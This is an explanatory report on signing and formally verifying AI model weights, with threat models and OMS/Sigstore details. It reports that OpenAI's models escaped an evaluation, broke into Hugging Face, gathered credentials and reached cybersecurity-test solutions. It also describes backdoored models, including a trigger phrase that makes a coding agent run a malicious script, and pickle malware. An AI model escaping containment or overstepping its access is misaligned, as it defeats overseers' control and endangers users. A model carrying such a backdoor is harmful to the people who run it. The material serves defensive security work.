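# Formal verification of signed provenance and attestation for AI model weights

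## What a signature on model weights says, and what it means to prove it

Model signing attaches a digital signature to an AI model's files so that people who download them can check where the files came from and whether anyone has altered them. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, to establish that a system has a stated property. For model signing, the goal is a theorem that states precisely what a person may conclude when the check on a downloaded model succeeds, and under which conditions.

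The most important files in a release hold the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A large model has billions of them, spread over several files, and nobody can tell by reading them whether one has changed. The release usually also contains a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a tool for signing such releases because, it says, the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that uses it. The files pass through websites, caches and disks on their way from one to the other. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, protects a file in transit, but as Sharif notes in a draft specification for model attestation, that protection ends when the connection does. A signature can be checked for as long as someone keeps it with the file.

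### Digests, signatures, certificates and attestations

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 256 bits whether the file is a one-page letter or a hundred gigabytes of weights. The digest can be used to identify the file because the same file always gives the same digest, and nobody should be able to find two different files that share one.

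A public-key signature scheme gives its user two linked keys, a private key to keep secret and a public key to publish. The private key turns a message into a signature, and anyone with the public key can test whether a signature fits a message. Without the private key, nobody should be able to produce a valid signature on a message that the key's owner never signed. Signing software applies the signature algorithm to a short digest of a model rather than to the whole model. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, explains that the signing framework Sigstore hashes the content and then signs the digest, for example with the widely used algorithm ECDSA.

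A public key is a number, and nothing in it identifies its owner. A certificate authority (CA) signs a statement, called a certificate, that a given key belongs to a given name or account. Anyone who already has the CA's public key can check the certificate and so learn the named party's key, but they rely on the CA to have checked the name before signing.

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact such as a model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts these statements by what they claim. Integrity claims tie a model to a digest, provenance claims describe the process and inputs that produced the model, and property claims cover anything else, such as a test score. In CoSAI's scheme, every claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". The usual format for attestations, the in-toto statement, has a matching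 structure. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes it as one or more subjects, a predicate type and a predicate. The subjects identify the artifacts, and the predicate contains the signer's claims about them.

### A release by publisher P

A small example shows how the parts fit together. Publisher P releases version 2 of a model through a hub H, a site that stores and distributes models. The release has four files: two with weights, one with the configuration and one with the tokenizer. A CA has already issued P a certificate that binds the name P to P's public key. P then takes these steps:

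1. P computes the digest of each file.
2. P writes a manifest M, which contains the model's name, the version number 2, and the name and digest of each of the four files.
3. P signs M with its private key, which yields a signature σ.
4. P uploads the four files, M, σ and the certificate to H.

Consumer C downloads all of this from H. C also runs a verifier, a program that already holds the CA's public key, and the verifier makes three checks:

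1. The certificate carries a valid CA signature and names P.
2. σ is a valid signature on M under the public key in the certificate.
3. The digest of each downloaded file equals the digest that M lists for it.

C accepts the release only if all three succeed. CoSAI recommends the same procedure in outline. It favors signing one manifest over signing each file separately because, with separate signatures, H could give C the weights of version 1 with the tokenizer of version 2, and each file would still carry a genuine signature. Deployed systems add particular file formats, short-lived certificates and public logs to this procedure.

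H signs nothing here, and C does not have to trust H to deliver the files unaltered. The signature also contains no information about H. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes a publisher who signs an artifact with Sigstore and uploads it to two registries. The signatures are identical, so a user cannot tell from them which registry supplied the copy.

### What C can learn from the check

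C may want to know whether these are the bytes that P signed, whether P is who it claims to be, whether this is the current version, and whether P's statements about the model are true.

If even one bit of a file changes, its digest no longer matches the one in the signed manifest. According to CoSAI, this guarantee covers only changes made after the producer signs and before the consumer verifies. Google (2025) concludes that signing lets each user trust a model only if nobody has compromised the infrastructure that trained it. Many users also never run the files that the publisher signed. They run a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and is not covered by the publisher's signature. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a third party usually makes that copy.

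C relies on the certificate, and so on the CA, to establish P's identity. C also has to decide in advance which name to look for. If C accepted any valid certificate, C would also accept a release from an attacker who holds a genuine certificate in the attacker's own name. The verification command in *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's announcement of its model-signing tool, therefore takes the claimed identity as an input from the user.

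A valid signature does not show that a release is current. Suppose P finds a fault in version 1 and releases version 2 to fix it. H can keep serving version 1 with its old manifest, signature and certificate, and every check succeeds because P did sign that release. The version number in the manifest helps C only if C knows from another source that version 2 exists. CoSAI is right that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering the model, but the distributor still chooses which of P's signed releases to hand over.

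Research on protocols often treats freshness as part of authenticity. *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols* (Paulson, 2001) defines a message that appears to come from Alice as authentic if Alice sent precisely that message and any nonces or timestamps in it correctly indicate how fresh it is. A nonce is a value used only once, which one party sends so that the other can prove that its reply is recent. P signs its manifest once for all consumers and never responds to a nonce from C, so it is clearer to separate the two properties for model releases. Authenticity means that P signed whatever C accepts as P's release, and freshness means that the accepted release is current and not an old one replayed.

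P's statements about the model raise a harder problem. Suppose P attests that it trained the model without a certain dataset. The signature ties the statement to P but, as Kainan and Hershman stress, does not show that its claims are true or that P included every relevant fact. CoSAI's scheme does let consumers believe a statement once they have decided to trust the signer and checked the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, they trust its author less in future. This depends on someone discovering the falsehood, which is often hard for claims about training data. Google (2023) conceded that signing "cannot answer every question" users have about a model and proposed adding SLSA. In this framework, the platform that builds an artifact issues a signed record of how it did so, and C has to trust that record.

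Ordinary signing thus addresses the bytes and the identity, while currency and truth need further mechanisms or outside evidence. Even favourable answers to all four questions would not show that the model is safe. P might sign a model that contains a backdoor, a harmful behaviour triggered by a chosen input, or might in good faith release a model that gives dangerous advice. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Liu and Tsai similarly note that a dishonest quantizer can sign a backdoored file just as validly as an honest one can sign a clean file.

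### A theorem about a mathematical model

To prove anything about the release protocol, a researcher first has to describe mathematically what P, H, C and the CA can do, what an attacker can do, and what counts as a violation. This description is called a model, and it is separate from the AI model in the files. The theorem then has the form "in this mathematical model, under these assumptions, this property always holds". In the example, the property might be that whenever C accepts a set of files as P's release, P has signed a manifest that lists exactly those files.

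*SoK*, a survey of computer-aided cryptography by Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, describes two ways a pen-and-paper security argument can fail. The argument may contain an error, or it may be correct while the attack lies outside the mathematical model. A proof checker is good at catching errors, although it can have bugs itself, but it cannot detect what the researcher left out of the model. According to the survey, computer-aided proofs "are only as good as the statements being proven", and most of them rely on implicit assumptions that even experts struggle to reconstruct.

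Researchers had formally proved that the handshake of WPA2, a Wi-Fi security protocol, keeps the session key private and confirms the identity of both parties. The KRACK attacks of 2017 still broke the protection of the traffic by making a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset the counters that the encryption depends on. The proved properties still held, because the attacker did not learn the session key or impersonate anyone during the handshake. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the proofs missed the flaw because they did not model when a device should install the key.

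The properties were also too weak. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties* uses Tamarin, an automated protocol prover, to analyze handshake models that are vulnerable to KRACK. These models violated none of the security properties that the Wi-Fi standard demands, so proving all of those properties would not have ruled out the attack. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later fixed both defects. It presents the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK, including how the handshake interacts with data encryption, and proves that the patched protocol meets its claimed guarantees.

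Assumptions can fail even when the steps and the property are right. Protocol analyses typically assume perfect hash functions. *Hash Gone Bad*, by Cheval, Cremers and colleagues, observes that most widely deployed hash functions are far from perfect, so an analysis may miss attacks that exploit their weaknesses.

A proof about P's release could go wrong in the same ways. The mathematical model might include C accepting the files but omit the later step in which C's software loads them. The proof might assume that the CA is honest when an attacker has taken it over. Or a researcher might prove authenticity when C wants the latest version and so needs freshness.

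### Symbolic and computational proofs

Protocol proofs come in two main styles, which treat the cryptography differently.

In the symbolic model, messages are formal expressions rather than strings of bits, and equations define what anyone can do with them. Barbosa and colleagues give the equation for encryption as Dec(Enc(m, k), k) = m, which means that anyone with the key k can recover the message m. A similar equation for signatures makes verification succeed on a message signed with the matching private key. The attacker can apply only the listed operations. Without P's private key, no sequence of them produces P's signature on a new manifest, so forgery is impossible by definition.

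The attacker is otherwise strong. The model goes back to Dolev and Yao, and its attacker can intercept, block, modify and craft messages (Barthe 2026, *Formalization of Security*). Paulson also gives the attacker the private keys of an unspecified set of compromised participants. The proof then has to rule out logical flaws, in which some unforeseen combination of messages leads an honest participant to accept the wrong thing. Lowe found such a flaw in the Needham–Schroeder protocol, where an attacker could sit between two honest parties without breaking any encryption. Barthe dates the extensive use of the Dolev–Yao model in protocol verification from that discovery. The strongest symbolic proofs cover any number of protocol runs, which matters because some protocols are secure only up to a certain number of simultaneous runs, as Barbosa and colleagues note.

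A computational proof represents messages as bitstrings and the attacker as a probabilistic algorithm with limited running time. The proof bounds the attacker's chance of winning a specified game. In the standard game for signatures, the attacker is given the public key, may request signatures on messages of its choice, and wins by producing a valid signature on any other message. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if every attacker that runs for at most time t wins with probability at most ε.

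Such a bound usually comes from a reduction, which turns any attacker A on the scheme into a solver B for a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. In the best case, Barthe explains, A's chance of winning is only slightly higher than B's chance of solving the problem, and B runs only slightly longer than A. An efficient attack on the scheme would then yield an efficient solution to the hard problem.

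The release by P shows what a computational theorem would look like. Assume that P and the CA follow the rules and keep their private keys secret, and suppose that C still accepts as P's release files that P never signed. Then the attacker must have forged the CA's signature on a false certificate, or forged P's signature on a false manifest, or found files that differ from P's and have the same digests. The chance that C accepts a false release is therefore at most the sum of three terms:

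Pr[C accepts a false release] ≤ ε(CA signature) + ε(P's signature) + ε(hash)

Each ε bounds the success of an attacker with roughly the same running time. A symbolic proof assumes all three are zero and concludes that C never accepts a false release.

Because of that simplification, a symbolic proof does not in general imply security under standard cryptographic assumptions, as *A Symbolic Logic with Concrete Bounds for Cryptographic Protocols* (2015) explains. Research that Abadi and Rogaway began has found conditions under which the implication holds, but its theorems give no concrete numbers for most schemes.

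*Seems Legit* (Jackson, Cremers and colleagues, 2019) points out that in many modern schemes one signature may verify against several public keys. The standard definition of unforgeability permits this, but the usual symbolic treatment of signatures implicitly assumes more than that definition provides. A rival who constructed a second key that verifies P's signature, and obtained a certificate for that key, could pass off the signature as their own. The harm would be slight, since anyone can download P's files and sign them under another name. The same trick could do more damage in a protocol that takes a valid signature as evidence that the signer held the private key at the time.

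## Who can attack a model on its way to the user

A threat model lists who might attack a system, what each attacker controls and what they can change from that position. An attacker may act at any stage of P's release. P trains the model, exports the weights to files, signs the manifest and uploads everything to H. H hosts the release, other sites may mirror or convert it, and C downloads the files and loads them into memory.

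### Training and export

An attacker at the training stage has some influence over the data or software that P trains with. The attacker might be an employee of P or someone who writes web pages that P collects. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that in model poisoning, the attacker trains a backdoor directly into the weights. Malware scanners miss the backdoor because they look for malicious code, and such a model contains none.

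A cheap way to do this is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. The Digital Trends article *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes work by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. After fine-tuning on ten poisoned examples, her model reliably wrote code that would let attackers run their own commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost under $100. But Paxton-Fear controlled the fine-tuning herself, so her result does not show how easily an outsider could slip ten examples into P's training data.

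At export, software copies the weights from the training system into the files that P will release. An attacker who can write to the storage holding those files can edit them before P computes their digests, and P will then sign the attacker's version. Even a small edit can be an attack. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes BadEngram, an attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe on the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they learned. In one controlled experiment, it changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters. P is unlikely to notice such an edit by inspecting the weights. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* plots the difference between a normal model and a backdoored one to show how little anyone can learn from it.

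### Signing

An attacker who steals P's private key can sign any manifest in P's name. An intruder on P's signing server may not need the key, because they can submit a false manifest for the server to sign, and the signature stays valid after they lose access. An attacker with the CA's private key can issue a forged certificate that binds P's name to the attacker's own key, without compromising P.

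These attackers still need a way to deliver files to C, because the signing key does not let them change files on H. Someone who steals only the password for H can't sign the files they upload. Signing therefore forces an attacker to obtain two things instead of one, provided that P keeps the signing key and the password for H apart. If a single build server holds both, an attacker who breaks into it gets both.

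### Upload, hosting and mirroring

P uploads the release with a password or an access token. Anyone who steals that credential can replace the files in P's repository, and H will present the new files as P's. The thief cannot sign a matching manifest as P but can delete the old manifest and signature. C then receives an unsigned release and is safe only if C's verifier rejects it. Joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which Help Net Security summarizes, advises companies to use signatures to confirm that they received the original file and to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk, but a company could follow that advice and still load the thief's files.

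An attacker inside H's servers can do the same to every repository on the site. It can also send C different files from everyone else, keep serving version 1 after P has released version 2, or raise a repository's download count to make it look popular. The operator of a mirror can do similar things to consumers who download from it. C can still run the full check if the mirror passes on the manifest, signature and certificate with the files, because the check doesn't depend on which site served them.

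### Conversion

P's signature does not cover a copy that has been quantized or converted to another file format, so C has to trust whoever converted it. A dishonest converter can add a backdoor during the conversion. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* lists model conversion, along with training and fine-tuning, as a point where backdoors can be added.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often result from many stages of modification and redistribution across jurisdictions. They conclude that this makes it easier for a single participant to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to determine who is accountable. A signature from P covers only the first step in this process.

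### Download and loading

An attacker between H and C may control a router or a company's proxy server. TLS already protects the files on this route, and P's signature would expose a change even if TLS failed.

Loading a model is dangerous because some model files contain more than numbers. Pickle, a Python format that developers have often used to distribute models, can run arbitrary code when someone opens a file. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that posed as a Qwen2 language model in March 2026 but held no real weights. Its 10.2 KB pickle file connected the victim's machine to a server from which the attacker could control it. The repository stayed up for three days and recorded 108 downloads. When it was discovered, every scanner on the site had either reported no issue or not yet run. An attacker can also use the chat template,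 which formats a conversation as text for the model. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes templates that corrupt the output only when a trigger phrase appears.

### Which attacks a signature check stops

The comparison of protections below assumes a correct check, which requires a verifier without bugs and a consumer who rejects every release that fails.

| Attack | What the attacker holds | TLS | Signature check | What else would help |
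|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering in transit | A point on the network between H and C | Stops it | Stops it | Nothing further needed |
| Replacement on the hub | P's account on H, or H's servers | No effect | Stops it | Nothing further needed |
| Impersonation by a similar name | Any account on H | No effect | Stops it only if C asks for the genuine publisher's name | A reliable source for that name |
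| Replay of an old version | H's servers or a mirror | No effect | No effect | A reliable source for the current version number |
| Stolen signing key | P's private key and a way to deliver files | No effect | No effect | Withdrawal of the key, and a public log where P can spot signatures it did not make |
| Poisoned training | Influence over P's training, or P's own position | No effect | No effect | Records of the training and tests for hidden behaviour, both incomplete |
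| Malicious code beside the weights | Any account on H, or P's own position | No effect | Stops only code that the expected publisher did not sign | Scanners, and file formats that cannot run code |

The last row depends on how the verifier compares the downloaded folder with the manifest. It will catch an added script if it checks that every file in the folder is listed in the manifest, but will miss the script if it only checks that every listed file is in the folder.

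### The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and redacts personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer identified malicious code in a Hugging Face repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's openai/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer described the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The imitators had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. Their one important change was to tell users to download the repository and run a script, `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems.

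`loader.py` began with decoy code that printed fake training output. It then called `_verify_checksum_integrity()`, which, despite its name, turned off the certificate checks that protect web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and passed it to PowerShell, a Windows command-line program. Further downloads led to a program that stole browser passwords and cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. On Linux and macOS, the PowerShell step failed silently.

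The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. This is good evidence that most of the likes were fake. The evidence on the downloads is less direct, and the download count can't be used to estimate how many people ran the script.

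A signature check could have protected a user who knew to ask for OpenAI's signature, if OpenAI had signed the genuine release. The imitators could not have produced that signature. But they could have obtained a certificate for a name of their own and signed every file in the repository. A user who took the expected name from the repository page would then have seen all three checks succeed. The check could also protect users only if they ran it before the script, contrary to the instructions on the page.

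A signature on `loader.py` would not have guaranteed what the script did either. HiddenLayer points out that the attackers could change the command on the text-sharing site without touching the repository. The script's effect would then have changed while its digest stayed the same.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered part of its production infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data processing to run code on one of its machines. From there, the intruder collected credentials for cloud services and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) has acknowledged that the intruder was its own AI models, which broke out during an evaluation.

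An intruder with such credentials may be close to the position of an attacker on H's servers, so consumers need to know whether it could have changed the models that the site distributes. Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that users host on the site). It made a stronger claim about its own software, which it said it had "verified clean".

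According to Shivam in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring*, the company's later forensic report counted about 17,600 actions by the intruder and found that the only customer content accessed was the solutions to a cybersecurity test, stored in five datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company also found no unauthorized change to its code and no unauthorized software package. The commentary cautions that the absence of an unauthorized package does not show that the intruder lacked the access to make one.

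Hugging Face may well be right that nobody altered the models, but a consumer who wanted to confirm this independently would need evidence that does not depend on trusting the affected servers. If the release is signed, C can compute the digests of the downloaded files and compare them with P's signed manifest. The manifest can even come from the affected site, because an intruder with full control of the site still could not forge P's signature, provided P kept its signing key elsewhere.

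For an unsigned release, C would need a digest from before the breach, either from C's own records or from someone who downloaded the model earlier. A match would show that the file had not changed since that download, but not who made it. The site's change history is weaker evidence, because an attacker with full control of the servers could rewrite it. The disclosure of 16 July includes no model digests and no logs that an outsider could check, so consumers of unsigned models had to rely on the company's word or on old copies.

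### ProjectDiscovery's backdoored Qwen model

In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery described in *How abliterated models can get you pwned* how it had built a backdoored version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba. The company said it wanted to find out how much work such a backdoor takes. It chose a model that could already call tools, meaning it could send commands for other software to run, so the training only had to redirect an existing ability.

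The training set had 625 examples, of which 500 were clean. In each of the other 125, the researchers added the phrase "bonsoir, Elliot" to the user's request and replaced the correct command with one that downloads a script and runs it. They trained a small set of extra weights on the training set while leaving the original weights fixed, then merged the two into an ordinary model of about 15 GB. The script sent private login keys and the contents of configuration files, which often hold passwords, to a server the researchers controlled.

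The researchers ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's AI programming tool. The model issued the malicious command in 50 of 50 test prompts with the trigger and the correct command in 50 of 50 without it. The backdoor's true success rate could be below 100%, since one that fired only 94% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one in twenty such tests. Training took about two and a half hours, and the total cost was under $50. With a smaller model and a simpler task, 15 poisoned examples among 1,500 made the backdoor fire between 75% and 98% of the time, depending on the training run.

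The company could have signed this model with its own key and a genuine certificate, like the dishonest quantizer that Liu and Tsai describe. Every check would then have succeeded for a consumer who asked for a release from ProjectDiscovery. A consumer who asked for Alibaba's signature would have rejected the files, so signing does stop the maker of a poisoned copy from passing it off as the original. If someone later discovered the backdoor, the signature would also link it to the signer.

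A consumer cannot make up for this by trying out the model. In the test on clean prompts, the backdoor had no visible effect, and the consumer does not know the trigger. Microsoft and NVIDIA, quoted by Help Net Security, argue for signatures by pointing out a limit of testing: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A consumer needs both signatures and behavioral tests, and a backdoor from a trusted signer can still escape them. In this case the signed files would not have determined the harm, because the script was on a website, where ProjectDiscovery could have replaced it months later.

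### From real attackers to the attacker in a proof

A symbolic proof replaces all these people and machines with a single Dolev–Yao attacker, which controls the network. The attacker's knowledge is a set of terms, the formal expressions that stand for messages. At the start, this set contains every name and public key, the private keys of all compromised participants, or agents, and some private keys for which the attacker has genuine certificates in its own names. The attacker adds every message that anyone sends to the set and can sign with any private key in it.

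This model does not need H as a separate participant, because H signs nothing and the attacker can send C anything that H could. The same formal attacker represents a thief with P's hub account, an intruder on H's servers, a dishonest mirror and a tampering network operator. It controls every route to every consumer at once, which makes it much stronger than most real attackers. A theorem that holds against it therefore covers all four cases without separate proofs.

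The stolen signing key corresponds to a compromised agent. If P is in the compromised set, the attacker can sign as P, so any authenticity theorem about P's releases must assume that P is outside the set. It must assume the same about the CA. The attacker can still replay version 1, which violates freshness but not authenticity.

Several of the attacker's powers disappear in this translation:

- The attacker cannot mislead C about the name. In the mathematical model, "OpenAI" and "Open-OSS" are simply different symbols, and C always knows which one it wants. The imitation of Privacy Filter succeeded by influencing a choice that the model takes as given.
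- The attacker cannot make a file harmful. A file is a term without contents, so a clean model and a poisoned one differ only as two arbitrary symbols do. A researcher could even let the attacker choose what P signs, and the theorem would remain true, because P did sign what C accepted.
- The attacker cannot do anything to C through the files. The history ends when C accepts them, before a pickle file or a loading script has a chance to run.
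- The attacker cannot profit from a missing signature. The C of the model always runs the verifier and always obeys it, while a real user may load an unsigned release or run a script first.
- The attacker cannot hide a change inside a conversion. The digest of a converted file is a new term with no relation to the original, so a proof about P's files implies nothing about the copy unless the researcher adds the converter as a participant.
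- The attacker usually cannot compromise someone for a limited time. In the simplest models an agent is either compromised throughout or never, which does not describe an intruder who used P's signing server for one weekend.

A researcher can restore some of these powers with more rules, such as one that adds an agent to the compromised set partway through a history. Poisoned weights are harder to include because the theorem would need a formal definition of a harmful model, and the verifier would need a way to recognize one from its files.

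## How a model release is signed and checked

P and C have to agree on exactly which bytes P signs and where C will find the signature. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) file format specifies both. The OpenSSF released version 1.0 of a Python library for signing models in April 2025. Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) announced the library's signature format as a separate standard in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, so other people can now write compatible tools in other languages. Project lead Mihai Maruseac says in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) that some users may prefer Go, C++ or Rust.

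### From four files to one signature file

OMS builds a signature in layers, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes from the inside out. To sign version 2 of the model, P's software takes these steps:

1. It hashes each of the four files with SHA-256 or another supported hash function.
2. It writes a manifest that pairs the path of each file with its digest.
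3. It turns the manifest into an in-toto statement, whose predicate type marks it as a model signature in format version 1.0.
4. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature into one envelope, in a format named DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope).
5. It wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle and adds the material for checking the signature, such as a chain of certificates.
6. It saves the bundle as a separate file, named `model.sig` by default.

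The software writes the same kind of bundle whether or not P uses Sigstore's online services. Because the signature is in its own file, P does not have to repackage the weights, and programs that don't support OMS can still load them. If P later changes the configuration file, P signs a new manifest, and consumers who already have the weights download only the new configuration file and bundle. Red Hat points out that if P had signed the release as a single block, P would have to re-sign and redistribute all of it.

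Descriptions of the format differ on where the statement lists the model's files. The library's manual, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), places the list among the statement's subjects. hsiangjenli's *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, which follows the verification code, places it in the predicate and also describes a single digest for the whole model. P's signature covers the entire statement, so C gets the same guarantee from either layout, but anyone writing a second verifier needs to know which one the signer used.

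P's manifest M contains the version number 2, but OMS does not yet have a place for it. Maruseac and colleagues list an optional section for annotations but mark it "future support coming", and the manual still describes signed model information as a plan. P could write the version number into one of the signed files, but C's verifier would not check for it there.

### The verifier's checklist

C's three checks become nine steps once C has to deal with a real bundle. Each step closes off a particular attack.

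1. Obtain the expected identity from a source other than the download. An attacker who can choose the name that C looks for can sign a false release under their own name and pass every later check.
2. Check that the certificate leads back to a CA that C already trusts. Without this check, an attacker can write a certificate for P's name themselves. If P signs with a plain key, C has to use its own copy of that key, since an attacker can put any key in the bundle.
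3. Compare the name in the certificate with the expected one. If C skips this, anyone with a genuine certificate can sign as P. In Sigstore, C must also compare the identity provider, the company that confirmed the signer's login. Otherwise an attacker could use the same name at a less careful provider.
4. Check that the signature fits the statement under the certified key. If C skips this, an attacker can copy P's certificate into a new bundle and write any manifest they like.
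5. With Sigstore, check the proof that the public log contains the signature, and check that P signed while the certificate was valid. Without the date, a thief could use an old signing key years later. Without the log proof, an attacker with a falsely issued certificate could sign without leaving a public trace.
6. Check that the statement is a model signature. P may sign other statements about the same files, such as a report that a test found a backdoor in them. An attacker could present that report as a release.
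7. Hash the downloaded files and compare the digests with those in the manifest. If C skips this, an attacker can replace the weights and leave P's bundle as it is.
8. Check that the folder contains every listed file and nothing else. Otherwise an attacker can delete the configuration or add a malicious script.
9. Refuse to load the model if any step fails. An attacker gains everything if C's software continues after a failure.

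The library covers most of this list but cannot do the first step for C. According to the manual, the library can sign with default settings, but for verification "there are no sensible defaults". The library then checks the signature before hashing the files. This order saves time because C can reject a forged bundle without reading the weights. C also cannot rely on the digests in the manifest until it knows who signed them.

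Red Hat demonstrates the eighth step on Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model. It signs the model, verifies it and then deletes the model's configuration file, after which verification fails. However, C can weaken this protection by choosing to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest, an option added in version 1.1.0, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. Since that version, the signature also records which files the signer left out, and the verifier can skip them automatically. Files used by the version-control program Git are left out by default, so C should not treat anything in those locations as signed.

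The ninth step has failed in practice. Version 1.0 of the command-line tool could report success and return a success exit code even when verification had failed, so an automated pipeline would have loaded an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

### A plain key, an organisation's certificate or a login

OMS does not specify how C comes to trust P's key. In the simplest arrangement, P generates a key pair and publishes the public key. The bundle then needs no certificate, but C has to get the key from a source that an attacker does not control. The release page on H is unsuitable because an intruder who can replace the model there can also replace the key. If someone steals the private key, P has to contact every consumer and persuade them to stop accepting signatures made with it.

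C needs only the root certificate of an organisation's CA to check any number of publishers whose certificates that CA issued. This suits a company that already runs a CA for its own software. P must still protect a long-lived private key, and C needs a way to learn that the CA has withdrawn a certificate. A self-signed certificate, in which P vouches for its own key, brings none of these benefits because C has to obtain it in advance, just like a plain key.

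Sigstore removes the long-lived key. Signing with it works as follows:

1. P's software generates a new key pair for this one release.
2. P logs in to an account with Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The identity provider returns a token, a short-lived signed message that names the account.
3. Sigstore's CA, named Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the new public key to the account. As Sigstore explains, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
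4. P's software signs the statement with the new private key.
5. Sigstore's public log, named Rekor, records the signature and certificate and returns a timestamp and a proof that the entry is in the log.
6. P's software stores the certificate and the log's proof in the bundle. P has no further use for the private key.

C can check the bundle long after the certificate has expired, because the timestamp shows that P signed before it expired. C therefore has to trust the timestamp as well as the certificate.

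| | Plain key | Certificate from an organisation's CA | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What C needs in advance | P's public key | The CA's root certificate and P's name | Sigstore's root keys, P's account name and its identity provider |
| What an attacker needs to sign as P | P's private key | P's private key, or control of the CA | P's account, or control of the identity provider or Fulcio |
| How long a stolen signing key is useful | Until consumers stop accepting it | Until the certificate expires or consumers learn of its withdrawal | Until the certificate expires, soon after signing |
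| Public record of a false signature | None | None | An entry in Rekor |

Maruseac recommends Sigstore because signers no longer have to manage keys or deal with leaks. The library supports the other methods because many organisations do not yet use Sigstore or already have a signing system that they want to keep. Google similarly argues for Sigstore on the grounds that the average developer does not want to manage keys or replace them after a compromise.

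P must now protect an account instead of a key. If P uses the same Google account to log in to H and to sign, an attacker who takes over that account can both replace the files and sign the replacements. P can reduce this risk by letting an automated build system sign. On GitHub Actions, for example, the certificate names a particular repository, workflow file and branch, and C can insist on exactly that combination. An employee's personal login is then not enough to sign a release, but anyone who can change the workflow file on that branch can still sign one.

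The log helps P only if P watches it for false signatures, as the manual advises.

### The current version and the next one

The library reached version 1.1.1 on 10 October 2025. In July 2026 Maruseac said that 1.2 would follow soon and that version 2 was in preparation. Version 1.1 supports these ways of signing:

- a plain private key;
- a certificate, either self-signed or from a public or private CA;
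- a key in a hardware device that supports the PKCS #11 standard, such as a USB security key;
- Sigstore's public service, or a private copy of it that an organisation runs itself.

Hardware keys and private copies of Sigstore came with version 1.1.0, as did support for BLAKE3, a fast hash function.

Version 2 is meant to reduce the number of signature files. An OMS signature file holds one statement, so a model with separate attestations for its training, tests and quantization soon has more signature files than weight files. The developers first proposed a single text file with one signed statement on each line. Maruseac objects that somebody could delete a line. The remaining signatures would still be valid, and C would not know that an unfavourable test result had been removed. The first version of OMS avoids this problem for a model's files by putting them all under one signature. A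 list of attestations is harder to protect this way because different parties add to it at different times.

### Hashing 140 gigabytes

Signing takes almost no time because P signs only a short statement. Hashing the weights takes longer. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, occupy 140 GB. If one modern processor core hashes 1 GB per second, an assumed but realistic speed for SHA-256, it needs 140 seconds to hash the whole model.

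Waiting more than two minutes to check a signature might be acceptable once, but *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking it every time someone uses the model. A company that starts a new server whenever demand rises would face that wait each time.

A second core does not speed up the hashing of a single file, because SHA-256 combines each block with the result for all the blocks before it and so must process them in order. The usual solution is to split the file into chunks and hash them separately. The OMS library can do this with chunks it calls shards, which are 1 GB each by default. Sixteen cores can hash the 140 shards of the 140 GB model in nine rounds of one second each, which cuts the time from 140 seconds to 9. But the computer also has to read the data. A drive that delivers 5 GB per second needs 28 seconds to read 140 GB, so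 with this drive, using more than five cores gives no further speedup.

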